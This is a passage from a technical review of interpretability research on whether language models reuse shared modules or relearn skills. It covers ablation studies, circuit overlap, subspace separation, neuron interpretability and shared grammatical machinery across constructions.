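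Earlier work found a clear language system in models but no consistent reasoning system. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after a layer, not a neuron inside an MLP block.

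Ablating the top 1 percent of these units severely damaged language ability in all ten models tested. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox" after this ablation, Mistral-7B repeatedly wrote "fool". When the same number of random units were ablated instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Even ablating 0.125 percent of units caused a notable drop on tests of grammar.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning and social inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing activity on hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing activity on stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They found specialized reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialized social units in four. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might be more specialized.

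A follow-up with larger models did not confirm this. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the units the method selected did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random ones. On a mathematics test, ablating the least active units did more damage than ablating the most active. On all three social tests, ablating the "mathematics" units did more damage than ablating the "social" ones.

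These failures may be due more to the method than to the models. A unit can be more active on hard arithmetic because the numbers are longer, without helping to find the answer. Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which is a better guide to what a model uses, but their results for social reasoning were also weak.

Findings from the two approaches also differ on how far reasoning depends on language. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't perform any task posed in words. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, ablating language neurons lowered scores on tasks in other domains by less than half a point.

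Part of the difference could come from how Han and colleagues ablate neurons. "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same grammar, so neurons that handle grammar probably have similar values on both. Swapping those values would do little harm even if the model needed the neurons to read the problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because setting the same neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points.

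The two groups also selected different things. Comparing sentences with nonsense finds whatever a model uses to read meaningful text, while comparing "key" with "keys" finds what it uses to choose a verb form. A model could need the first for every task and the second only for grammar. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues set the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero and asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. It got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead set the top physical reasoning neurons to zero, the model wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

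### Why separate parts might form

One explanation for specialization in the brain is that it saves energy. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, and activating only a small set of neurons for each task reduces that use. The models that Han and colleagues studied specialized even though their training objective did not penalize active neurons, so specialization does not require pressure to save energy.

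The researchers propose that the pressure comes from two forms of interference. The first arises while the model processes text. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, it may need to narrow down the suspects by deduction, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while parsing the sentence. If the same neurons represent all of these in a mixed code, the model may confuse one with another.

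The second form of interference arises during learning. If the same neurons handle physics and grammar, a training step that improves the model's physics can make its grammar worse. Han and colleagues suggest that interference alone may be enough to produce modules in any system that has to solve many kinds of problem.

They did not test this by varying the amount of interference, and other explanations are possible. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists several that research on simulated evolution has considered: reduced interference, goals that keep changing while their subgoals stay the same, noise in how genes produce traits, and a penalty on connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), penalizing simulated networks for their connections made them both more modular and better at their tasks. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity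 in multitask neural networks* (2026) likewise finds that training that favors sparsity can produce modules in networks with several tasks.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) provides more direct evidence that interference alone is not enough to produce modules. Networks trained on tasks with a modular structure found non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise, or when the noise did not depend on how active a neuron was. They became modular when trained with a penalty that combines a neuron's activity with the strength of its outgoing connections.

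One reason may be that a network with enough dimensions can keep different pieces of information separate without giving each its own neurons. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that a simple readout may then solve even complex tasks from an unstructured code. Language models have thousands of dimensions in their residual streams, but they also have far more to represent than these small networks, so it is hard to say which case they resemble.

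Specialization by domain could also have a simpler cause. In the networks of Csordás and colleagues, sharing depended on where inputs entered and outputs left. Arithmetic and emotions involve different words in both the prompt and the answer, so gradient descent might train different neurons for them just because those neurons happen to connect the relevant inputs and outputs, whether or not mixing the two domains would do harm.

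### Domains are broader than skills

Han and colleagues show that models specialize by domain, but this doesn't settle whether models learn a skill such as addition once or separately in each context. One of the domains, formal reasoning, includes addition, syllogisms, sorting and predicting what a program will print. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats draw on the same neurons, and that mathematics and code share more neurons than tasks from different domains do. But they give only an average for formal reasoning, not separate averages for arithmetic, logic and code, so there could be large differences within the domain.

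Of its 190 pairs of tasks, 63 are of the same kind (both arithmetic, both logic or both code) and 127 are mixed. The reported average overlap of 14.2 percent could arise if pairs of the same kind overlapped by 27 percent and mixed pairs by 8 percent, which would suggest fairly distinct systems for arithmetic, logic and code. It could also arise if every pair overlapped by 14.2 percent, which would suggest a single system for formal reasoning.

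The choice of tasks also shapes the result. Han and colleagues chose and grouped their tasks to match four known brain networks, and they describe the groupings as hypotheses because many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scans. Tasks chosen on another basis, such as whether they require comparing two quantities, might reveal groups that cut across the four domains. The model might use the same neurons or different ones to make comparisons in arithmetic, in physics and in judging which of two people is the boss's favorite.

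Evidence about reuse needs tasks whose common steps are known in advance. Researchers can arrange this more easily in small networks.

### Rules with known parts

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images show a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks one of these conditions. A network could learn a single template for the whole arrangement, or separate detectors for "inside" and "touching" and combine them.

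To find out, they froze each network and used masks over its weights to search for a subnetwork that detects "inside" while ignoring "touching". Csordás and colleagues had used a similar method. If the detectors are separate, this subnetwork should do well when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition and badly when it breaks the "touching" condition. With the subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern.

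Many of the networks showed this pattern, including image networks and a small language model, BERT-Small, which learned similar tasks about grammatical agreement. The separation was not always complete. Image networks that learned a rule about contact and number seemed to detect contact in a compact subnetwork but number more diffusely. Three sets of results, including the weak one for this rule, did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights, where the search for a mask can still find some apparent structure.

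Lepori and colleagues trained their image networks without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so the separation did not depend on that penalty. They also found that BERT-Small produced separate subnetworks more consistently when it was pretrained on general text, which is a reason to expect more modularity in language models than in small networks trained from scratch on one task. Pretraining gave no such benefit for images.

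Lepori and colleagues argue that Csordás and colleagues missed modules in the SCAN networks because they never searched for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat". This is fair, but it doesn't affect the double-addition test, which looked for the same operation in two places. Lepori and colleagues also tested each detector only within the kind of task the network had learned. Their results are therefore evidence of specialization, but leave open whether a network would use one "inside" detector for two different tasks.

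### Circuits that contain other circuits

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) came closer to testing reuse by comparing ten ways of editing a string of symbols. Given A B C, for example, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C and "reverse" returns C B A. Several of these could use copying as a step. The researchers trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on all ten operations and their combinations. For each operation, they then searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that could perform it while all other activations were held at their average values.

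Copying had the smallest circuit, and the other circuits largely contained it. The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" could also copy, and the "repeat" circuit got 90 percent of copying examples right. The copying circuit could not perform the other operations. This is consistent with the network using one copying mechanism in several operations and adding other components for each.

However, overlap was a poor indicator of shared function. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse at one another's tasks than some circuits that overlapped less. The circuits are also large enough to overlap substantially by chance. The one for "prepend" kept 39 percent of activations, and two unrelated circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24.

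Faithfulness scores can also mislead, because different operations often produce the same symbol at the same position. When Mondorf and colleagues averaged over the whole output, the copying circuit scored 0.64 on "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols. It scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols, because it kept copying.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", but together they got 78 percent of examples right. The researchers take this as a sign of some modularity. But a combined circuit also includes more of the full network, which can already perform "echo", so we should expect some improvement. Combining circuits could also make performance worse. The "reverse" circuit got up to 96 percent of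 reversals right by itself but 45 percent when combined with "swap", so these circuits don't fit together as cleanly as functions in a program.

The search for small circuits may also miss relevant activations, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, because it stops at a set that is sufficient for the task. If the network had a second copying mechanism, the search could leave it out, and the circuits would seem to share the only one. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to add seem to have contained spare adders of this kind.

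## The view that the answer depends on the unit examined

Some researchers have looked for modules among whole attention heads and MLP blocks, others among single neurons, single weights, or directions that involve many neurons. On a third view, these choices account for much of the disagreement. A network can look modular when examined in one kind of unit but not in another, so failing to find an adder among its neurons does not show that it has none.

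### The same tasks in components and in neurons

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the same tests on units of two sizes, components and individual MLP neurons. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the recipient in sentences about two people, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, each with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

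The researchers scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task, using a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points. The top 10 percent of units for each example formed that example's circuit. The units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit.

They asked how much of an average example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, which measures consistency. They also set circuits to zero and compared the damage:

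specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A model seems to use the same components for every task but different neurons for each one. Most of the neurons it uses for addition also differ from one addition problem to the next.

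Part of the component result follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made up of 10 percent of the model's components contains 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap index must be at least 22/26, or about 0.85. Removing any task's circuit also sets almost every MLP block to zero, which should ruin performance on every task. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any neurons.

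This explains less of the result in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up most of each circuit. Even there, the circuits for two tasks shared 45 to 49 percent of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. Such a head may be important for every task without performing the computation specific to any of them.

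Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Ablating the components exclusive to addition, however, removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

### Why neurons change from sum to sum

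A recurrence of 3.9 percent is low, but higher than chance would produce. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The models therefore use a small core of neurons for most examples of a task.

A single mechanism can use different neurons for different inputs, so the other 96 percent need not mean that a model solves each sum in its own way, as an extreme form of the relearning view would hold. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, responds to 6 + 9 but not to 2 + 3. A full set of such features would work like a printed addition table, in which 36 + 59 and 12 + 43 require different entries. The model could still use the same table in exercises, tax forms and citations. Testing for reuse would require comparing the same sum in two contexts, but Li and Subramani compared different sums in a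 single context.

Li and Subramani's results on the recipient task show how this can happen. They repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

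For addition, recurrence rose from 4 percent to 41 percent when the unit changed from neurons to features, while specificity stayed about the same on average across tasks. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the model and the sums were the same and only the unit changed. But it comes from one small model, and recurrence on the other five tasks rose much less or not at all.

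The answer also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated everything with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary slope with one from a modified backward pass. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while those that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A list of the components that a model uses for addition may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

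The contrast between components and neurons was more robust. With relevance patching, the specificity gap was 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. Fixing units at their average values instead of zero gave similar results. The contrast also fits Han and colleagues' finding that a model's most important neurons differ by domain. These results do not show whether the contrast holds in much larger models or on multi-step tasks.

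### Two skills in two neurons

Neurons may also be the wrong unit for a simple geometric reason. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that skill A adds a signal of strength a along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and that skill B adds a signal of strength b along (1, −1)/√2. The activity of the two neurons is then

h = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Later layers can recover both signals exactly, because (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = a and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = b. The two skills do not interfere, even though each neuron carries both.

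If a researcher sets the second neuron to zero, both readings become (a + b)/2. Each skill keeps half its own signal and picks up half of the other's. If the researcher instead subtracts whatever lies along (1, 1)/√2, the activity that remains is b(1, −1)/√2, so A disappears and B is unharmed. With a = 4 and b = 2:

| Intervention | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Set the second neuron to zero | 3 | 3 |
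| Remove the direction of A | 0 | 2 |

A study of single neurons would find two hopelessly mixed skills here, while a study of directions would find two perfect modules.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees is enough to separate A and B because their directions are perpendicular. If A instead lies along (1, 0) and B along (1, 1)/√2, subtracting everything along (1, 0) also removes half of B's reading. A researcher can avoid this by changing to the slanted coordinates z = (h₁ − h₂, √2 h₂), which equal (a, b). Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back removes A and leaves B unchanged.

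Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they often attribute this to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for example when features are perpendicular but do not line up with neurons. The example with A and B is one such case, because it has two signals in two dimensions.

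Adding a third skill to the same two neurons would create superposition. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, removing one also removes a quarter of the signal from each of the others. In general, the fraction lost is c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Slanted coordinates cannot prevent this loss, because two coordinates cannot represent three independent signals. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, most pairs of directions can be close to perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.1, the loss is only 1 percent, so removing one skill may do little harm to the others even in a network with a great deal of superposition. The losses would accumulate if a skill took up many directions.

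### Fitting subspaces to functions

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such directions automatically. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block should hold what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. The researchers fit Q under three increasingly loose restrictions. A permutation can only reorder the coordinates, so it tests whether the functions already use separate units. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate them, as in the first version of the two-neuron example. An invertible matrix can also stretch and slant them, as in the second version, though the researchers limit the distortion.

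For language models, the two functions were syntax and semantics. The training data paired each of 3,900 sentences with a paraphrase, which has the same meaning, and with a sentence that has the same grammatical structure but different words. "The sailor mended the boat" and "The doctor opened the window" would be a pair of the second kind. Training pulls paraphrases together in the semantic block and sentences with the same structure together in the syntactic block. For each block it minimizes the average of

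−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two sentences within that block, x⁺ is the partner of sentence x, the xⱼ are unrelated sentences, and τ controls how heavily the closest ones count.

The test used 627 new sentences. To test syntax, Saha and colleagues hid one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases and checked whether it was the nearest neighbor. The syntax score is

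(success in the syntactic block − success in the semantic block) / success in the syntactic block.

A score of 1 means that only the syntactic block finds the match, and 0 means that both blocks do equally well. The semantics score reverses the roles.

| Model | Score | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Semantics | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
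| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Semantics | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Semantics | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing rotation, which suggests that syntax and semantics occupy largely different directions but not different coordinates. Permutations are also harder to optimize than rotations, so some of their failure could come from the search. The scores are ratios, so they don't show how often either block found the right sentence.

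The larger limitation is that Saha and colleagues read syntax from one part of the activity and meaning from another, but did not remove the syntactic part (an ablation) to check whether the model's grammar got worse. They name behavioral tests of this kind as a next step.

They ran ablations on small recurrent networks. In one experiment, a network received noisy evidence about the motion and color of a stimulus, along with a signal specifying which to report. They fitted an invertible matrix and then removed one block at every time step.

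| Intervention | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Remove the motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Remove the color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remove the rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion almost to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, but barely affected accuracy on color. Permutations and rotations revealed no such division in these networks. The last row shows that judging motion and judging color also depend on something shared, so neither subspace is a self-sufficient module.

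### Whether a flexible map would find modules anywhere

Saha and colleagues used 3,900 sentences to fit an invertible matrix for GPT-2 XL. The model's layers have 1,600 dimensions, so the matrix contains 2.56 million adjustable numbers. A map this flexible might be able to divide any network into any two parts.

They tested this on the recurrent networks with an index equal to the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. For the figures in the table above, this is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. In the control experiment, the fitted maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone did not produce the division.

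Some pairs of functions were also hard to separate. Saha and colleagues trained other recurrent networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate selected pairs. For two tasks with no common step, the index reached 0.70 in one type of network and 0.47 in another. When both tasks required the network to compare two stimuli, and one added a delay or a cue about which stimuli to attend to, the index was at most 0.05 under any setting.

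This last result is also relevant to reuse. If a network had learned a separate comparison procedure for each task, as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned separate adders, a flexible map might have separated them. The map's failure to do so is consistent with a single shared procedure, but also with two procedures too entangled to separate. The researchers did not test whether a subspace fitted to comparison in one task carries out comparison in the other.

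For image models, the researchers separated the content of a picture from its style, and shuffling the content and style labels reduced the separation to chance. They ran no such control on language models. The paired sentences in the test were new, so memorizing the training pairs can't explain the high scores. But even with a shuffled-label control, high scores under an invertible map may mean only that syntax and meaning are both easy to read from the activity. If each property can be read with a different linear formula, the map can use those formulas as its coordinates and will seem to have separated the properties. The rotations are more informative because they keep the coordinates at right angles, and the ablations in recurrent networks are more informative still.

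### The case for single neurons

If skills usually lie along mixed directions, most neurons should be hard to understand. That was the prevailing opinion for years, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition, which models use to fit in more circuits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this opinion was mostly mistaken.

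Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reexamined a famous neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour, which both have. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and later acquire related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

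A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

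These figures depend on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. For example, the history of the "iy" neuron makes its offshoots understandable, but ablating the neuron could still affect both a spelling task and a text about home repairs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more formal tests, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

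*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron concern both computer security and the Bible, but its output is the same name each time. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

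In the terms used for larger modules, the "John" neuron is a reused part, and a researcher who saw it in the circuits for both facts might wrongly attribute the overlap to superposition. But it is a very small part, and a model can have neurons with clear meanings and still spread addition over thousands of them, or combine them differently in each context. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's related worry that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture of the model.

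Other work supports neurons as a unit without showing that they are the smallest useful one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. But two other methods work on parts of a neuron, which would offer little if every neuron represented only one concept. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, changed a concept with less collateral damage when they intervened on only a range of a neuron's activation than when they masked the whole neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use rotations to separate concepts within a neuron's weights.

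### Why both findings can be right

A model can have both readable neurons and mixed coordinates because they occur in different parts of it. Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers studied neurons inside MLP blocks. Saha and colleagues used the output of a whole layer, which in a transformer is normally the residual stream, and averaged it over the tokens of a sentence.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. If a model stored Rh instead of h, where R is a rotation matrix, each block could undo the rotation when reading (W₁Rᵀ in place of W₁) and reapply it when writing (RW₂ in place of W₂). Ignoring rescaling, the model would give the same answers. Training therefore has little reason to align syntax with particular coordinates, and permuting the coordinates should reveal little. Inside an MLP block, however, the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately,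 so rotating the neurons would change the computation, and a network can benefit from giving a neuron its own meaning.

The recurrent networks offer some support for this explanation. Saha and colleagues trained them with two nonlinear functions. With softplus, which lets a unit output nearly zero, 74 percent of units specialized in one of two unrelated tasks, and ablating single units separated the tasks well. With tanh, which ranges from negative to positive values, only 30 percent specialized and ablating single units failed to separate the tasks, but rotations still revealed separate subspaces. Whether a network's modules line up with its neurons may thus depend on the choice of nonlinear function, which has little to do with whether the network has modules.

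### What probes and ablations can miss

The motion-and-color networks also show that a probe can mislead by finding information in a direction the network does not depend on. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicts the motion evidence, and it accounted for 77 percent of the variance. Removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. Another direction almost perfectly predicted the signal for which property to report, and removing it made no more difference. The network can't do the task without that signal, so it must get the information in some other way.

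An ablation with no effect is just as ambiguous, since other parts may compensate for the damage. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. The same problem arises with a whole duplicate mechanism, such as the spare adders that Csordás and colleagues suspected in their networks.

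A large effect can mislead too, because a model that stops answering correctly may still have the knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had undergone "unlearning", or training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods it tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### What the three views predict

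The third view is compatible with either of the others, because a skill could turn out to be shared or duplicated once researchers look at the right unit. But a researcher who finds no module can always propose another unit, so the view needs predictions that could fail. The most useful prediction is that a subspace fitted to a skill in one context will also control that skill in another, even if the two contexts share few neurons.

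The table shows how a strong form of each view applies to addition in plain sums and in journal citations. Transfer here means that further training on plain sums also improves addition in citations.

| | Skills relearned in each setting | Shared modules | Answer depends on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Low between the two kinds of sum in every unit, apart from common inputs and outputs | Higher between the two kinds of sum than between addition and unrelated skills | High in components even for unrelated skills, low in neurons, and high in a well-chosen subspace |
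| Cross-task ablation | Removing what adds in plain sums leaves citations intact | Removing it breaks both kinds of sum and spares grammar | Removing components breaks nearly everything; removing neurons does patchy damage; removing the subspace breaks both kinds of sum and spares grammar |
| Transfer | Little or none | Strong between the two kinds of sum, weak to unrelated skills | Strong where the two kinds of sum share a subspace, so that neuron overlap is a poor guide to it |

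## Grammar: whether different constructions and languages share machinery

Linguists describe grammar as rules that hold across many constructions and, with variations, across many languages. English verbs agree with their subjects in statements, questions and relative clauses, as do Russian and Spanish verbs. A language model could handle all of this with a single mechanism, a separate one for each construction, or a separate one for each language.

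### Kinds of agreement in English

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 rules of English in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It used BLiMP, a test set with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each rule, where one sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks the rule.

For each rule, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They then selected the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most, in absolute size, between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. As in the experiments by AlKhamissi and colleagues, a unit is one number in the stream after one layer.

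When the researchers split a rule's sentence pairs in half and repeated the search on each half, the two sets of selected units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent. When they randomly labeled grammatical sentences instead, the overlap was 1.03 percent, close to the 1 percent expected by chance. The method therefore probably doesn't just pick units with unusually large values.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the same rule by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Google's Gemma 3 4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7B model, so the selected units hardly matter in some models.

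The table shows what share of one rule's units also belonged to another rule's set.

| Kind of agreement | Rules of the same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Rules outside agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these cats") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the cats sleep") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girls hurt themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

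These are shares of a single set, so 23 percent corresponds to a Jaccard index of only about 0.13.

Outside agreement, the sharing of units followed linguists' categories much less closely. For example, rules about quantifiers shared 2.1 percent of their units with one another and 3.0 percent with rules in other categories. No unit belonged to all 67 sets, although one in Gemma belonged to 52. This is evidence against a single grammar mechanism, at least one that would show up in individual units.

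One control weakens the case for shared agreement machinery. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but breaks no grammatical rule. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 percent, less than the overlap between kinds of agreement but more than that between agreement and other grammatical rules. Some of the units that kinds of agreement share may therefore respond to any change of noun or verb.

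The ablations also tested each set of units only on its own rule. They don't show whether removing the units for "the cats sleep" would also impair agreement in "these cats", which is the more direct test of reuse.

### Questions, relative clauses and "any"

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a shared mechanism outside agreement, for filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for example, "who" is the object of "liked", but the usual place for an object, after the verb, is empty. The same dependency occurs in relative clauses, direct questions and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared".

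Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching on seven of these constructions. In the 16-layer model Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads (two in the eighth layer and one in the tenth) stood out in all seven. They carried information about the filler to the verb, where the model has to predict either the end of the sentence or an object such as "her". The pattern was different when the model had to recall which country a capital belongs to over a similar distance in the sentence. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a mechanism shared across the constructions, though in different layers.

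The researchers then multiplied the output of these three heads by up to 1.5. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences in BLiMP mostly rose or stayed the same, even for types of gap not in the original analysis. Accuracy also rose for subject-verb agreement, but only where other words separated the subject from the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally, not only fillers and gaps.

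The result was the opposite for "any" and "ever", which need a context such as negation, a condition or a question. For example, "No student has ever" is grammatical, but "The student has ever" is not. The important components varied across eight such contexts, and with negation the information moved in earlier layers. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because the rule depends on meaning as well as structure.

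Here too, the amount of sharing found depends on the unit measured. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that pairs of filler-gap rules shared an average of only 13.2 percent of their top units, while Kumon and Yanaka found the same few attention heads at work in every filler-gap construction. The second result may partly reflect the large size of heads as units, since earlier comparisons found the same components in the circuits of unrelated tasks. But this can't fully explain it, because the contexts for "any" and "ever" had no such heads in common.

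### Circuits for form and circuits for use

Formal linguistic competence means knowing the rules of a language, and functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or understand people and situations. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) tested whether language models separate the two, as the brain seems to, with one network for all formal tasks.

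They chose five tasks of each kind:

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Name the recipient of a gift |
| Match a pronoun to a person's gender | Track which object is in which box |
| Choose between "never" and "ever" | Recall the color of an object |
| Name a category ("Roses are a type of flower") | Give a year later than the one in the text |
| Form the plural of an invented word (one "trult", two "trults") | Name a country's capital |

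The researchers studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They scored every edge by attribution patching, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. During this test, all other edges carried activity from a contrasting prompt, such as one with "key" instead of "keys". On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of a model's edges, and the one for object colors contained 3.00 percent.

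The table gives the median results for pairs of different tasks.

| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplies the circuit |

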